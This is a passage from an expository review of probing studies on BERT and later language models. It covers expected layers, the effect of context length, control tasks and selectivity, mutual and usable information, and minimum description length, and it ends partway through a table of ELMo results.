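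The mixing weights come from a single probe that uses the same mixture for easy and hard examples. If layer 15 still contains what the probe needs for the easy examples and also helps with the hard ones, the probe can put most of its weight there, even if the easy examples were already solvable at layer 2. In line with this, the largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layer that improved the score. In the made-up examples above, the score stops improving at layer 3, where the mixing weight is largest, so the centre of gravity (2.65) is higher than the expected layer (1.42).

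The expected layer indicates roughly how much of the network must be included before a probe's score stops rising. The centre of gravity indicates which layers a probe relies on when all of them are available. Neither measure identifies a layer where BERT performs part-of-speech tagging. The centre of gravity is also approximate, because a mixing weight multiplies a whole vector, so the same weight gives a layer more influence on the mixture if its vectors contain larger numbers.

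### Sentences that break the order

Researchers can also use the cumulative probes to follow the predictions for a single sentence from layer to layer. One example on Tenney and colleagues' poster is a baseball sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". The entity probe first labels "toronto" as a geopolitical entity, the category for cities and countries, and changes to the correct label, organization, between layers 3 and 7. The semantic role probe's prediction is already stable by layer 2 or 3 at ARG1, the thing that gets "smoked". The classical pipeline would assign the name's type first and its role later.

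Another example, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", is ambiguous because "china today" is the name of a broadcaster. At first, the probes label "today" as a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech probe switches to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity probe switches from date to organization in layers 4 and 5. The role probe's score for ARG0, the agent, starts to rise only in layers 6 to 9. Here the predictions do follow the pipeline order, but each probe's first prediction is wrong and changes to the correct one in later layers.

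Tenney and colleagues interpret the Toronto example as BERT revising a low-level decision using higher-level information. The timing is compatible with that, but it doesn't show that the semantic role caused the change. BERT may have mixed "playoffs" into the vector for "toronto" at the same depth, which could be enough to suggest a team. The role is also easy to guess, since a noun directly after an active verb is usually its object. The examples show that an average order over thousands of sentences need not hold for each one, but they can't show how often it fails in ordinary text, because Tenney and colleagues selected ambiguous sentences for this analysis.

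### How distance changes the ranking

Tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are. A verb and its object are often adjacent, but a pronoun can be a dozen words from the name it refers to. If combining distant words takes more layers, coreference could have a high expected layer because of distance rather than because it is semantic.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested this with BERT-base on the same tasks as Tenney and colleagues, except part-of-speech tagging. For each example they computed a context length, the distance from the first to the last token that the spans cover. For a single span this is the length of the phrase, and for a pair of spans it includes any words in between. They trained each probe on all the examples, sorted the test examples into ranges of context length (0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9 or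 more), and computed an expected layer for each range.

The expected layers for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations all rose as progressively longer examples were added to an initial set of short ones. Each of these tasks involves two spans, so in a longer context BERT usually has to connect words that are further apart.

This effect can reverse the order of two tasks. In this made-up example, entities have a higher expected layer than dependencies at both lengths:

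| Task | Expected layer, short | Expected layer, long | Share of short examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 4 | 7 | 90% | 4.3 |
| Dependencies | 3 | 6 | 20% | 5.4 |

Overall, dependencies are 1.1 layers higher, but among examples of the same length they are one layer lower, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The calculation assumes that context improves the score equally for short and long examples. Otherwise, the groups with larger gains would count for more.

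Slobodkin and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT-base. Named entities had a higher expected layer than dependencies in all four length ranges. But if all the entities came from the 3–5 range and all the dependencies from the range of 9 or more, dependencies would have the higher expected layer. Semantic roles were also higher than constituents in every range, and a dataset with only short role examples and only long constituents would reverse that order.

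To compare tasks fairly, they borrowed a measure from causal analysis, the natural direct effect. It is the difference between two tasks' expected layers when both have the same distribution of lengths:

NDE = Σ_c [E(ℓ | c, task 2) − E(ℓ | c, task 1)] × P(c | task 1)

Here c is a range of context lengths, E(ℓ | c, task) is a task's expected layer in that range, and P(c | task 1) is the share of task 1's examples that fall in it. In the made-up example, giving dependencies the same mix of context lengths as entities lowers their overall value from 5.4, which is 1.1 above the value for entities, to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3, which is 1.0 below it.

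In the real data, matching the lengths changed the difference between two tasks by up to 1.24 layers. One difference became more than 50 times larger, but mainly because it started at no more than about 0.025 layers. Another shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%. These changes are substantial in a 12-layer network, where many tasks are only a layer or two apart.

By choosing a different distribution of lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks, about 4% of the 5,040 possible orders. This count is a worst case, since it may require one dataset to contain only short examples and another only long ones.

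Some of the length-matched results do support the pipeline claim. Constituents come before semantic roles at every length, as they would in a classical pipeline. Dependencies come before named entities, which matches the order in Tenney and colleagues' summary but not in their figures for BERT-large.

Context length is an imperfect measure of how much context a label requires. "Toronto" is a single word, so it falls in the shortest range, but its correct label depends on "smoked" or "playoffs", which are outside the span. The measure works better for pairs of spans, but the deciding word may still lie outside both. Because Slobodkin and colleagues trained each probe on all lengths together, a probe may also have seen few long examples, which could affect how its score rises with depth.

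Whether to control for distance depends on the purpose of the comparison. Distance is part of what makes coreference hard, so someone who wants to know how many layers of BERT a coreference probe needs on ordinary text should keep the natural distances. The controlled comparison is necessary for the stronger claim that coreference becomes readable late *because* it is semantic. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original results but objected to that interpretation.

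### From small structures to large ones

*Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the expected layer to the sentence's tree structure instead of to separate tasks. It uses the structural probe, which estimates distances in the dependency tree, to compare two sizes of structure. Small structures include subject and object noun phrases and prepositional phrases, such as "in the playoffs". The large structure is the main verb and the words that depend directly on it.

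In BERT, the small structures became readable in the lower layers and the large ones higher up, so the syntax tree seems to emerge from the bottom up. The distance between words might explain this order, because the words inside a noun phrase are usually close together, while the main verb can be far from the head of its subject. The result also fits Slobodkin and colleagues' finding that examples with longer contexts need more layers. A difference between syntax and semantics can't explain the order, because both kinds of structure are syntactic.

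### Other probes and other languages

In *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) placed surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence from this study and the similar one by Tenney and colleagues, and found that neither conclusively supports such a separation.

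Their own probe, GridLoc, accounts for a token's position in the sentence as well as the layer, and they also compared training rounds and random seeds. They found regularities that were stronger than the differences between layers, and argued that depth alone may be the wrong way to describe how BERT organises linguistic information. Neither an average over all tokens nor the centre of gravity can show such patterns, the latter because a probe has only one set of mixing weights.

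De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, looked for the same order in Dutch. They probed BERTje, a BERT model trained on Dutch, and mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Both have 12 layers. The four tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency labeling, named entities and coreference. The first two each had a Wikipedia dataset and a news dataset, so there were six datasets.

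For every layer they trained two probes, one on that layer alone and one on a mix of that layer and all the layers below it. Their probes combined the vectors within a span using a small recurrent network instead of the original probes' weighted sum, so they could learn to use the order of the words in a phrase, which the weighted sum ignores.

Both models showed an order similar to English BERT's. The mixing weights mostly peaked between layers 5 and 9, always earlier in mBERT than in BERTje. The curves for Wikipedia and news text were nearly the same, so genre seems to matter little, at least for the two grammatical tasks. But two datasets with the same annotation scheme may also have similar distances between words, so this consistency doesn't answer Slobodkin and colleagues' objection.

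De Vries and colleagues suggest that mBERT peaks earlier because it has to choose among subwords from many languages when it fills in a blank, so it may start preparing its output sooner, but their experiment didn't test this. mBERT's probes also gave less weight to layer 0 than BERTje's did, except in coreference. This makes sense because the same subword can belong to unrelated words in different languages, so its context-free vector carries less information about any one of them.

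Dutch is closely related to English, so the results show only that the order isn't specific to the original BERT or its training text. De Vries and colleagues note that it is still an open question whether the order holds for languages outside the Indo-European family.

### Different layers within one task

De Vries and colleagues also examined part-of-speech tagging more closely, using the Wikipedia data and the single-layer probes. Each of the two models has 13 layers, counting layer 0, so every word received 26 predictions. All 26 were correct for 85% of the words. The analysis covers the other 1,720 words, which at least one probe got wrong.

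A single expected layer for part-of-speech tagging hides differences between word classes. Scores for closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, rose over about the first six layers and then stayed level. Among open classes, which regularly gain new words, nouns and proper nouns became readable quickly, while scores for verbs kept rising for longer. Scores for adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers, where the probes increasingly confused them with other classes.

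A probe's label for a word can change from right to wrong and back across layers. The Dutch word "maar" can be a conjunction ("but") or an adverb. In a sentence about "the free but responsible" person, it is a conjunction, but BERTje's probes label it an adverb in layers 4, 5 and 10. They also label the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, though they label it correctly in all the other layers. De Vries and colleagues point out that the word has something in common with a name, so the middle layers may represent it partly by its meaning.

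Cumulative scoring can't detect such losses well, because each probe still has access to the earlier layers. If an adjective is easy to identify from layer 2 but not from layer 10, a probe that mixes layers 0 to 10 can still use layer 2. On some tasks, adding a layer improved the cumulative probe even though that layer alone did worse than the one below. In those cases, the layer contained some new information, or made it easier to read, while other information had become harder to extract.

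Adding a layer sometimes lowered the cumulative score slightly. A probe could ignore the extra layer, so de Vries and colleagues took these drops as a sign of overfitting, in which a probe fits the training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The expected layer is calculated from the same changes in score, so overfitting can distort it too.

These studies support a weaker claim than the title *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* suggests. In BERT, on ordinary text, a probe needs fewer layers for parts of speech and phrases than for coreference, and Dutch models show a roughly similar order. The exact ranking of the tasks in between depends on the dataset and the measure. The experiments also don't establish that BERT completes one stage and uses its output for the next. Even if the network computes two kinds of information independently, one can become readable later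 because it takes more steps to compute.

### What left-to-right attention leaves out of a span

Most large language models since BERT process text from left to right, as GPT does, so a token's vector contains no information about later tokens at any layer. This restriction changes what a layer-by-layer comparison can measure.

In a left-to-right encoder, the vector for "Mary" is the same in "Mary pushed John" and "Mary was pushed by John", because it can draw only on "Mary" and whatever comes before. A probe that receives the vectors for "Mary" and "pushed" must therefore get the information about their relation from the vector for "pushed", which can reflect whether "was" precedes it. In BERT, either vector could contain this information.

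The limitation is more serious when the decisive words come after both spans. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", the end of the sentence shows that "they" are the characters. If the sentence ended "because they have paid for a show", "they" would be the audiences. A left-to-right model gives "characters", "audiences" and "they" the same vectors in both versions, so any edge probe must give the same answers for both and be wrong on at least one, however many layers or parameters the model has.

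The model may still work out the reference and represent it in the vectors for later words, such as "happy", which the probe doesn't receive. A researcher could also give the probe the vector of the sentence's last token, but that would remove the restriction that makes edge probing informative about particular spans.

One-sided context hurts ordinary coreference less, because a pronoun usually follows the name it refers to, so the pronoun's vector can include information about that name. The first GPT's gain on ordinary coreference was almost as large as BERT's, which is consistent with this explanation. The Winograd-style scores were too noisy to show whether one-sided context hurt GPT on that task.

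Left-to-right attention also affects the expected layer. An example that the probe can't solve at any depth produces no systematic gain, so it doesn't contribute to the expected layer. If those examples are the ones that BERT resolves in later layers, coreference will seem to become readable at an earlier layer in a left-to-right model, even if the model handles the remaining examples just as BERT does. A fair comparison would include only examples whose decisive words come before the end of the later span.

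### The order in later models

The broadest test on later models is in an October 2025 version of the paper by Li and Subramani. They probed each layer of 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, for eight linguistic tasks in English. The order resembled BERT's: syntax was most readable in early layers, semantics and entity information in the middle, and discourse phenomena, including coreference, in later layers.

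This is evidence that the broad order is not specific to BERT, since the models differ widely in size, training data and direction of attention. But most of the objections to the BERT results also apply here. All 25 models were tested on the same sentences, so the consistent order could reflect the same differences in distance between tasks each time.

The version that Li and Subramani published at the ACL conference in July 2026 still covers 25 models but narrows its focus to two properties of single words in six languages: inflection and lexical identity (the dictionary word that a token is a form of, such as "walk" for "walked"). Linear probes could identify inflection throughout the models. Lexical identity was easiest to identify in the early layers and became steadily harder with depth.

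The published results therefore don't test whether syntax comes before semantics, but they do show why "readable at layer 3" and "located at layer 3" are different claims. Inflection is readable almost from the start and stays readable, so its expected layer would be low even though later layers contain it too. Lexical identity is more like the Dutch adjectives, since it is easy to read in early layers but becomes harder to extract as the vectors change. In the pretraining runs that Li and Subramani examined, inflection also settled early, while the representation of lexical identity kept changing.

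Acevedo and colleagues separated the syntactic and semantic components of sentences in DeepSeek-V3 and compared the two across layers. The components had different profiles, so even in a model that large, depth does not affect all linguistic information in the same way. However, the study compared vectors for whole sentences, so the profiles don't show whether semantic roles become readable before coreference.

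The six earlier reviews that Graichen and colleagues build on place much of transformers' syntactic information in the middle layers. Graichen and colleagues found that research on syntax in transformers concentrates heavily on English and on BERT, so many of the studies behind this generalisation examined the same model in the same language and offer less independent support than their number suggests. The edge probing results also only partly agree with it. In BERT-large, the expected layers for constituents and dependencies are in the first quarter of the network, while their centres of gravity are just above its midpoint.

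## Does a high score reflect the encoder or the probe?

Even with a frozen encoder, a high score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the encoder learned in pretraining. Suppose the encoder's vectors preserve every word of the sentence and its position. A large enough probe with enough training data could recover the words and learn to parse them, as a parser trained from scratch does. It would score well even if the encoder had learned nothing about grammar. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate how much of a score comes from the probe, and the results sometimes conflict.

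### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with language. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word type one of the 45 Penn Treebank tags, with common tags more likely than rare ones. If "play" gets the preposition tag, every "play" in the corpus is labeled a preposition, whatever sentence it appears in.

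Pretraining can't have encoded these labels in the vectors, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorize that word's tag. Even a probe that memorizes perfectly can only guess the tags of words that aren't in the training set, so the highest possible score is a little below 100%.

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

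Hewitt and Liang built a second pair of tasks around dependency edges. The probe here receives the vectors for the whole sentence, unlike an edge probe, and has to pick out each word's head. In the control version, each word type follows one fixed rule, again chosen at random: it attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words with a single table of weights and has no hidden layer.

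The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer. The MLPs have 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Dropout is a training technique that sets some of the numbers, here 40%, to zero at random.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
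| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, with dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |

(The paper's text gives the bilinear probe without dropout a selectivity of 16.7, but according to its table this figure belongs to the version with dropout.)

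The linear probe and the one-hidden-layer MLP are almost equally accurate at real part-of-speech tagging (97.2% and 97.3%), but the MLP is far better at memorizing random tags, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. On dependency edges, the same kind of MLP did slightly better on the random task than on the real one. These results show that the MLPs had the capacity to memorize a great deal, but not that they learned the real tasks by memorizing words.

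Dropout was the most popular way of restraining a probe, but it made the MLPs even less selective on part-of-speech tagging. This is probably because dropout discourages a classifier from learning patterns that occur only in the training sentences. In a control task, a word such as "play" has the same tag in the training and test sets, so memorizing tags still helps on new sentences.

Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the one-hidden-layer MLP still tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, but its control accuracy fell to 80.6%, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Penalizing large weights also helped at some settings. Training on fewer sentences helped too, but on dependency edges it also lowered the real score considerably. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, are larger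 than necessary.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the linear and MLP probes' mistakes. The MLP often labeled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. They suspect the MLP combined separate signs of a plural and a proper noun into a category that ELMo's vectors did not indicate. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. But the MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", so its extra capacity also helped it draw real distinctions.

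### Selectivity can reverse a comparison

Probes usually predict parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. Its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second, so which layer ranks higher depends on the measure.

Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings. A probe on that layer can get many tags right by recognizing the word. A probe on the second layer can rely less on this shortcut, so more of its accuracy must come from other information in the vectors. They found a similar contrast with an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's embedding layer. The network's accuracy of 96.3% was close to the second layer's, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

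The pattern is less clear for dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective with every probe, but in their table the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

Selectivity is also an odd measure for ranking layers. If a layer makes word identity harder to read but changes nothing else, its control accuracy falls and its selectivity rises, even though it represents parts of speech no better than before. High selectivity makes memorization a less likely explanation for a score, but it doesn't show that one layer holds more grammatical information than another.

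### Does the control task measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang assume that the control score is due to the probe, because random labels can't be in the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption by running the same control task on two encoders, the pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. An MLP probe modeled on the one in edge probing scored 69.58% on the pretrained encoder and 45.71% on the random one. The probe and the labels were the same, so the difference must come from the encoder. To memorize a tag for each word, a probe first has to identify the word, and some encoders make that easier than others.

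They ran this test because two standard checks gave conflicting results for their method, which replaces the probe with a prompt. The input is the sentence followed by a repeat of the span, and GPT-2 predicts a special label token next. GPT-2's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a prefix of up to 200 artificial tokens placed before the sentence.

| Method | Part of speech, pretrained | Control, pretrained | Selectivity | Part of speech, random |
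|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

The prompt has the lowest selectivity of the three. But on the random encoder it scores barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself. Li and colleagues trust the second result. The prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, though, so a random GPT-2 may be unable to do the task however much the prefix could learn. A low score on a random encoder can therefore mean that the method depends on a trained network rather than that it learns little by itself.

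The prompt may also score higher on the pretrained encoder for a simpler reason. It repeats the span after the sentence, so GPT-2 can use the words that followed the span's first appearance. An ordinary edge probe lacks that information because GPT-2's attention runs only from left to right.

### Untrained encoders and the size of the training set

Results from random encoders raised doubts about probing before control tasks existed. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared recurrent encoders trained on several tasks, including translation and predicting the next word, with untrained ones with random weights. The probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. The table gives its part-of-speech accuracy on a random encoder and on the best kind of encoder, a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The baseline gives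 each word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

| Training data for the probe | Baseline | Random encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the probe's training data, pretraining the encoder on 63 million sentences improves the score by only about three points over a random encoder. With 1% of the data, the gap grows to 20 points and the random encoder falls below the baseline. Results are similar for supertags, 1,327 detailed labels that specify how each word can combine with others. The gap grows from about 8 points to more than 20.

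Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the random encoder was identifying the neighboring words and memorizing which tag goes with each combination. This strategy needs many examples, because most combinations are rare. To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a token's vector. Probes on the random encoders did better than probes on any of the trained ones. Trained encoders are still better for tagging, so their advantage must come from something other than a more accurate record of the nearby words.

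Reducing the training data is an easy check for anyone who already has a probe, but there is no obvious amount to use. The random encoder's deficit could be 3, 6 or 20 points depending on the amount.

### Could the probe be using the neighboring words?

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, applied the same neighbor test to BERT. They trained a small MLP with 64 hidden units to choose the neighboring word from a vocabulary of 8,282. It identified the next word 62.3% of the time from a layer 3 vector, and the previous word 51.2% of the time from a layer 2 vector. From layer 0 vectors, it identified either one at most about 12% of the time. Accuracy peaked at 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three positions away. Even when such a probe is wrong, it may have picked a similar word, such as another form of the same verb,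 which is often just as useful for predicting a grammatical label.

Giving an edge probe only the vectors inside its spans is a weaker safeguard if those vectors also identify neighboring words. If the vector for "pushed" reveals that the previous word is "was" and the next is "by", the probe can learn from its training labels that this combination marks a passive. The probe would then have learned the grammar itself, using only the identities of the words from the encoder. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this explanation the context-only hypothesis and argue that any study claiming to find linguistic structure should be able to reject it.

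They argue the usual comparisons can't do this. Layer 0 has no information about neighboring words, so beating it shows only that context helps. A control task tests memorization of single words and doesn't involve their neighbors. A random encoder does mix in the neighbors, but a trained encoder might beat it just by recording them in a more convenient form, for example by giving similar words similar vectors.

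This last reply weakens the hypothesis somewhat. An encoder that records whether the next word is a determiner, rather than the exact word, has already done part of the grammatical analysis. ELMo's dependency scores also count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because they remained good over long distances even though the record of individual words fades within two or three positions. The hypothesis remains plausible for part-of-speech tagging and short phrases.

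It also offers another explanation for the order in which tasks appear across BERT's layers. A word's immediate neighbors are easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, while words two or three positions away are easiest to recover from layers 5 and 6. Part-of-speech tagging depends mainly on the nearest words and parsing on a wider range, so the probes could produce something like a pipeline order even if BERT's layers differed only in the range of surrounding words they encode.

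Kunz and Kuhlmann also found that restricting the training data doesn't always favor contextual vectors. They trained probes to label dependencies from BERT's layer 6 and from layer 0, which isn't contextual, using up to 4,096 examples. With 1,024 examples or fewer, the layer 0 probes did better. An informal look at the errors suggested that these probes learned the easiest relations faster, such as the one between "the" and its noun, because layer 0 identifies "the" so clearly. This doesn't contradict Zhang and Bowman, who compared against an untrained network. But it does mean that a layer that lets a probe learn from fewer examples doesn't necessarily represent more grammar.

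### The data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the purpose of the whole exercise. If probing is supposed to measure how much information the vectors contain about a label, they argue, then the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the label and R is the vector. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the label, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed once the vector is known. The mutual information is therefore the average number of bits saved by knowing the vector.

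The data-processing inequality is a basic theorem about this quantity. If a vector is the output of a fixed calculation f on the sentence S, then:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A calculation on a sentence can lose information about a label, such as a word's part of speech, but can't create any. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does.

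The vectors also contain no less information about T than the sentence does, provided that no two sentences produce the same vectors. A function can then turn the vectors back into the sentence, and applying the inequality to this function gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; BERT(S)). Together, the two inequalities make the amounts equal. The condition is reasonable for BERT, since two different sentences are very unlikely to produce exactly the same long list of real numbers. It fails for individual vectors in a left-to-right encoder, because different sentences can produce the same vector.

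The argument doesn't depend on what BERT learned, because a random encoder that gives every sentence different vectors also contains exactly as much information as the sentence. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish an encoder that has learned grammar from one that has learned nothing. A perfect probe would measure only how far the words in a sentence determine their labels, which is a property of the language.

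Pimentel and colleagues also conclude, contrary to Hewitt and Liang, that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. A real probe never extracts all the information, so its result is a lower bound on the true amount, and the best probe gives the closest bound. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between extracting linguistic structure and learning the task, and no reason to penalize memorization, since people also memorize much of what they know about words. On the plural proper nouns, they reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall and is therefore less likely to mislead.

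They then estimated these quantities for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 MLPs for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word type a fixed vector. English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.39 remained given fastText vectors and 0.23 given BERT vectors. For dependency labels, the entropy was 4.48 bits, of which 1.00 remained with fastText and 0.45 with BERT.

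BERT's gain over fastText on dependencies is 0.55 bits, or 12% of the label's entropy, the largest in any language on either task. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline. But the percentage is small mainly because the words themselves already remove most of the uncertainty. BERT removes 55% of the 1.00 bits that fastText leaves.

For part-of-speech tagging in six of the eleven languages, the estimates for BERT were lower than those for fastText. In theory this is impossible, because a BERT vector also identifies the word. But even the best of 50 MLPs couldn't extract everything from a limited training set, so the results depended partly on how easily a probe can extract information, which the experiment was designed to ignore.

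### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues accept that an encoder may make information easier to extract, and recommend that probing research define ease of extraction more precisely. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides such a definition. Its motivating example is an intercepted coded message about an enemy's plans. Someone with unlimited computing power could in principle decrypt the message, so it contains full information about the plans, but a reader without the key can learn almost nothing from it. Decryption makes the information usable, although it adds no information in the ordinary sense.

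The definition starts with a family of permitted predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers on a vector. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cost, in bits, at which any member of V can predict the label Y from X. The cost of one prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave the right answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest cost without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

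If the family V includes every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. For smaller families, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, so processing the input can increase V-information.

Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and a label applies when exactly one of them is 1. The two numbers determine the label completely, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But a linear classifier can do no better than give both answers a probability of one half. Its average loss is then 1 bit per example, the same as without the numbers, so the usable information for linear classifiers is 0. If an encoder adds a third number, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they are the same, a linear classifier can read the label directly from it, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The encoder has added no information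 that wasn't already in the input, but it has computed something that a linear classifier can't.

*Data Checklist* (2024) compares the effect to how word vectors are easier to learn from than raw word sequences. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a representation contains a lot of information about a label, but in a form so nonlinear that little of it is usable.

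Xu and colleagues' theory answers the objection that an encoder can't add information. In edge probing, the projection, pooling step and MLP define a family of predictors, and the gain over layer 0 estimates how much more information that family can use after BERT has processed the sentence. Every result is therefore relative to a family, so a bilinear probe and an MLP can give different but correct answers about the same vectors. The theory doesn't determine which family a linguist should choose.

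Measuring usable information doesn't solve the memorization problem either. Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that predictor. An MLP that gets 92.8% of the control labels right has therefore found a lot of usable information about them. To separate such labels from real ones, a measure has to account for how hard the labels are to learn.

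### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, take this into account by treating probing as data compression. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, and Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send that label, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, and sending it would also take bits.

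The online code gets around this by having both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive. They agree in advance on its design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each when there are K possible labels. Both then train a probe on that block, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If t₁, t₂, …, t_S are the points at which the blocks end, the total is:

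L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ comes from the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

In a made-up example, 80 labels of four possible kinds are divided into blocks that end after the 10th, 20th, 40th and 80th labels. The successive probes give the correct labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 with encoder A, and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 with encoder B.

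| Labels sent | Examples seen by the probe | Bits, encoder A | Bits, encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 20 × 0.322 = 6.4 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| 41–80 | 40 | 40 × 0.152 = 6.1 | 40 × 0.152 = 6.1 |
| Total | | 42.5 | 66.1 |

The last two probes are equally good, so an ordinary score wouldn't distinguish the encoders. B's description is over 50% longer because its probes needed more examples to perform that well. Voita and Titov retrained the probe on ten growing portions of the data, from 0.1% to 50%. The method therefore includes the comparison of training-set sizes that Zhang and Bowman made by hand, without having to pick one size.

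Their second method, the variational code, counts the probe's weights in the code length and removes units the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 units in the first and 35 in the second for real part-of-speech tags, and 272 and 260 for control labels. The online and variational codes gave similar results, so if a probe can learn a regularity from few examples, a small probe can usually express it.

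Description length improved on accuracy most clearly in the control task on ELMo's embedding layer. An MLP scored 96.3% on the random labels and 93.7% on the real tags, so its selectivity was negative. The online code took 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real tags, which shows that the random labels were much harder to learn even though the probe's final score on them was higher. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random labels in eight, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

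Description length and selectivity give opposite rankings of ELMo's other layers. The code for real part-of-speech tags took 96 kilobits on the first layer and 115 on the second, so the tags are easier to learn from the first. Selectivity was higher on the second layer because random labels are harder to learn from it. Description length is the better guide to how accessible the tags are, because obscuring the words doesn't improve a layer's score. Description length was also more stable than accuracy, which ranked the two layers differently depending on the random seed.

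### Trained and random ELMo on the edge probing tasks

Voita and Titov then applied the online code to seven of the edge probing tasks, using the randomized ELMo with pretrained embeddings that Tenney and colleagues had tested. The table gives accuracies and code lengths for the embedding layer and the first layer above it.

| Task | Accuracy, layer 0 | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, layer 0 | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random |
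|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
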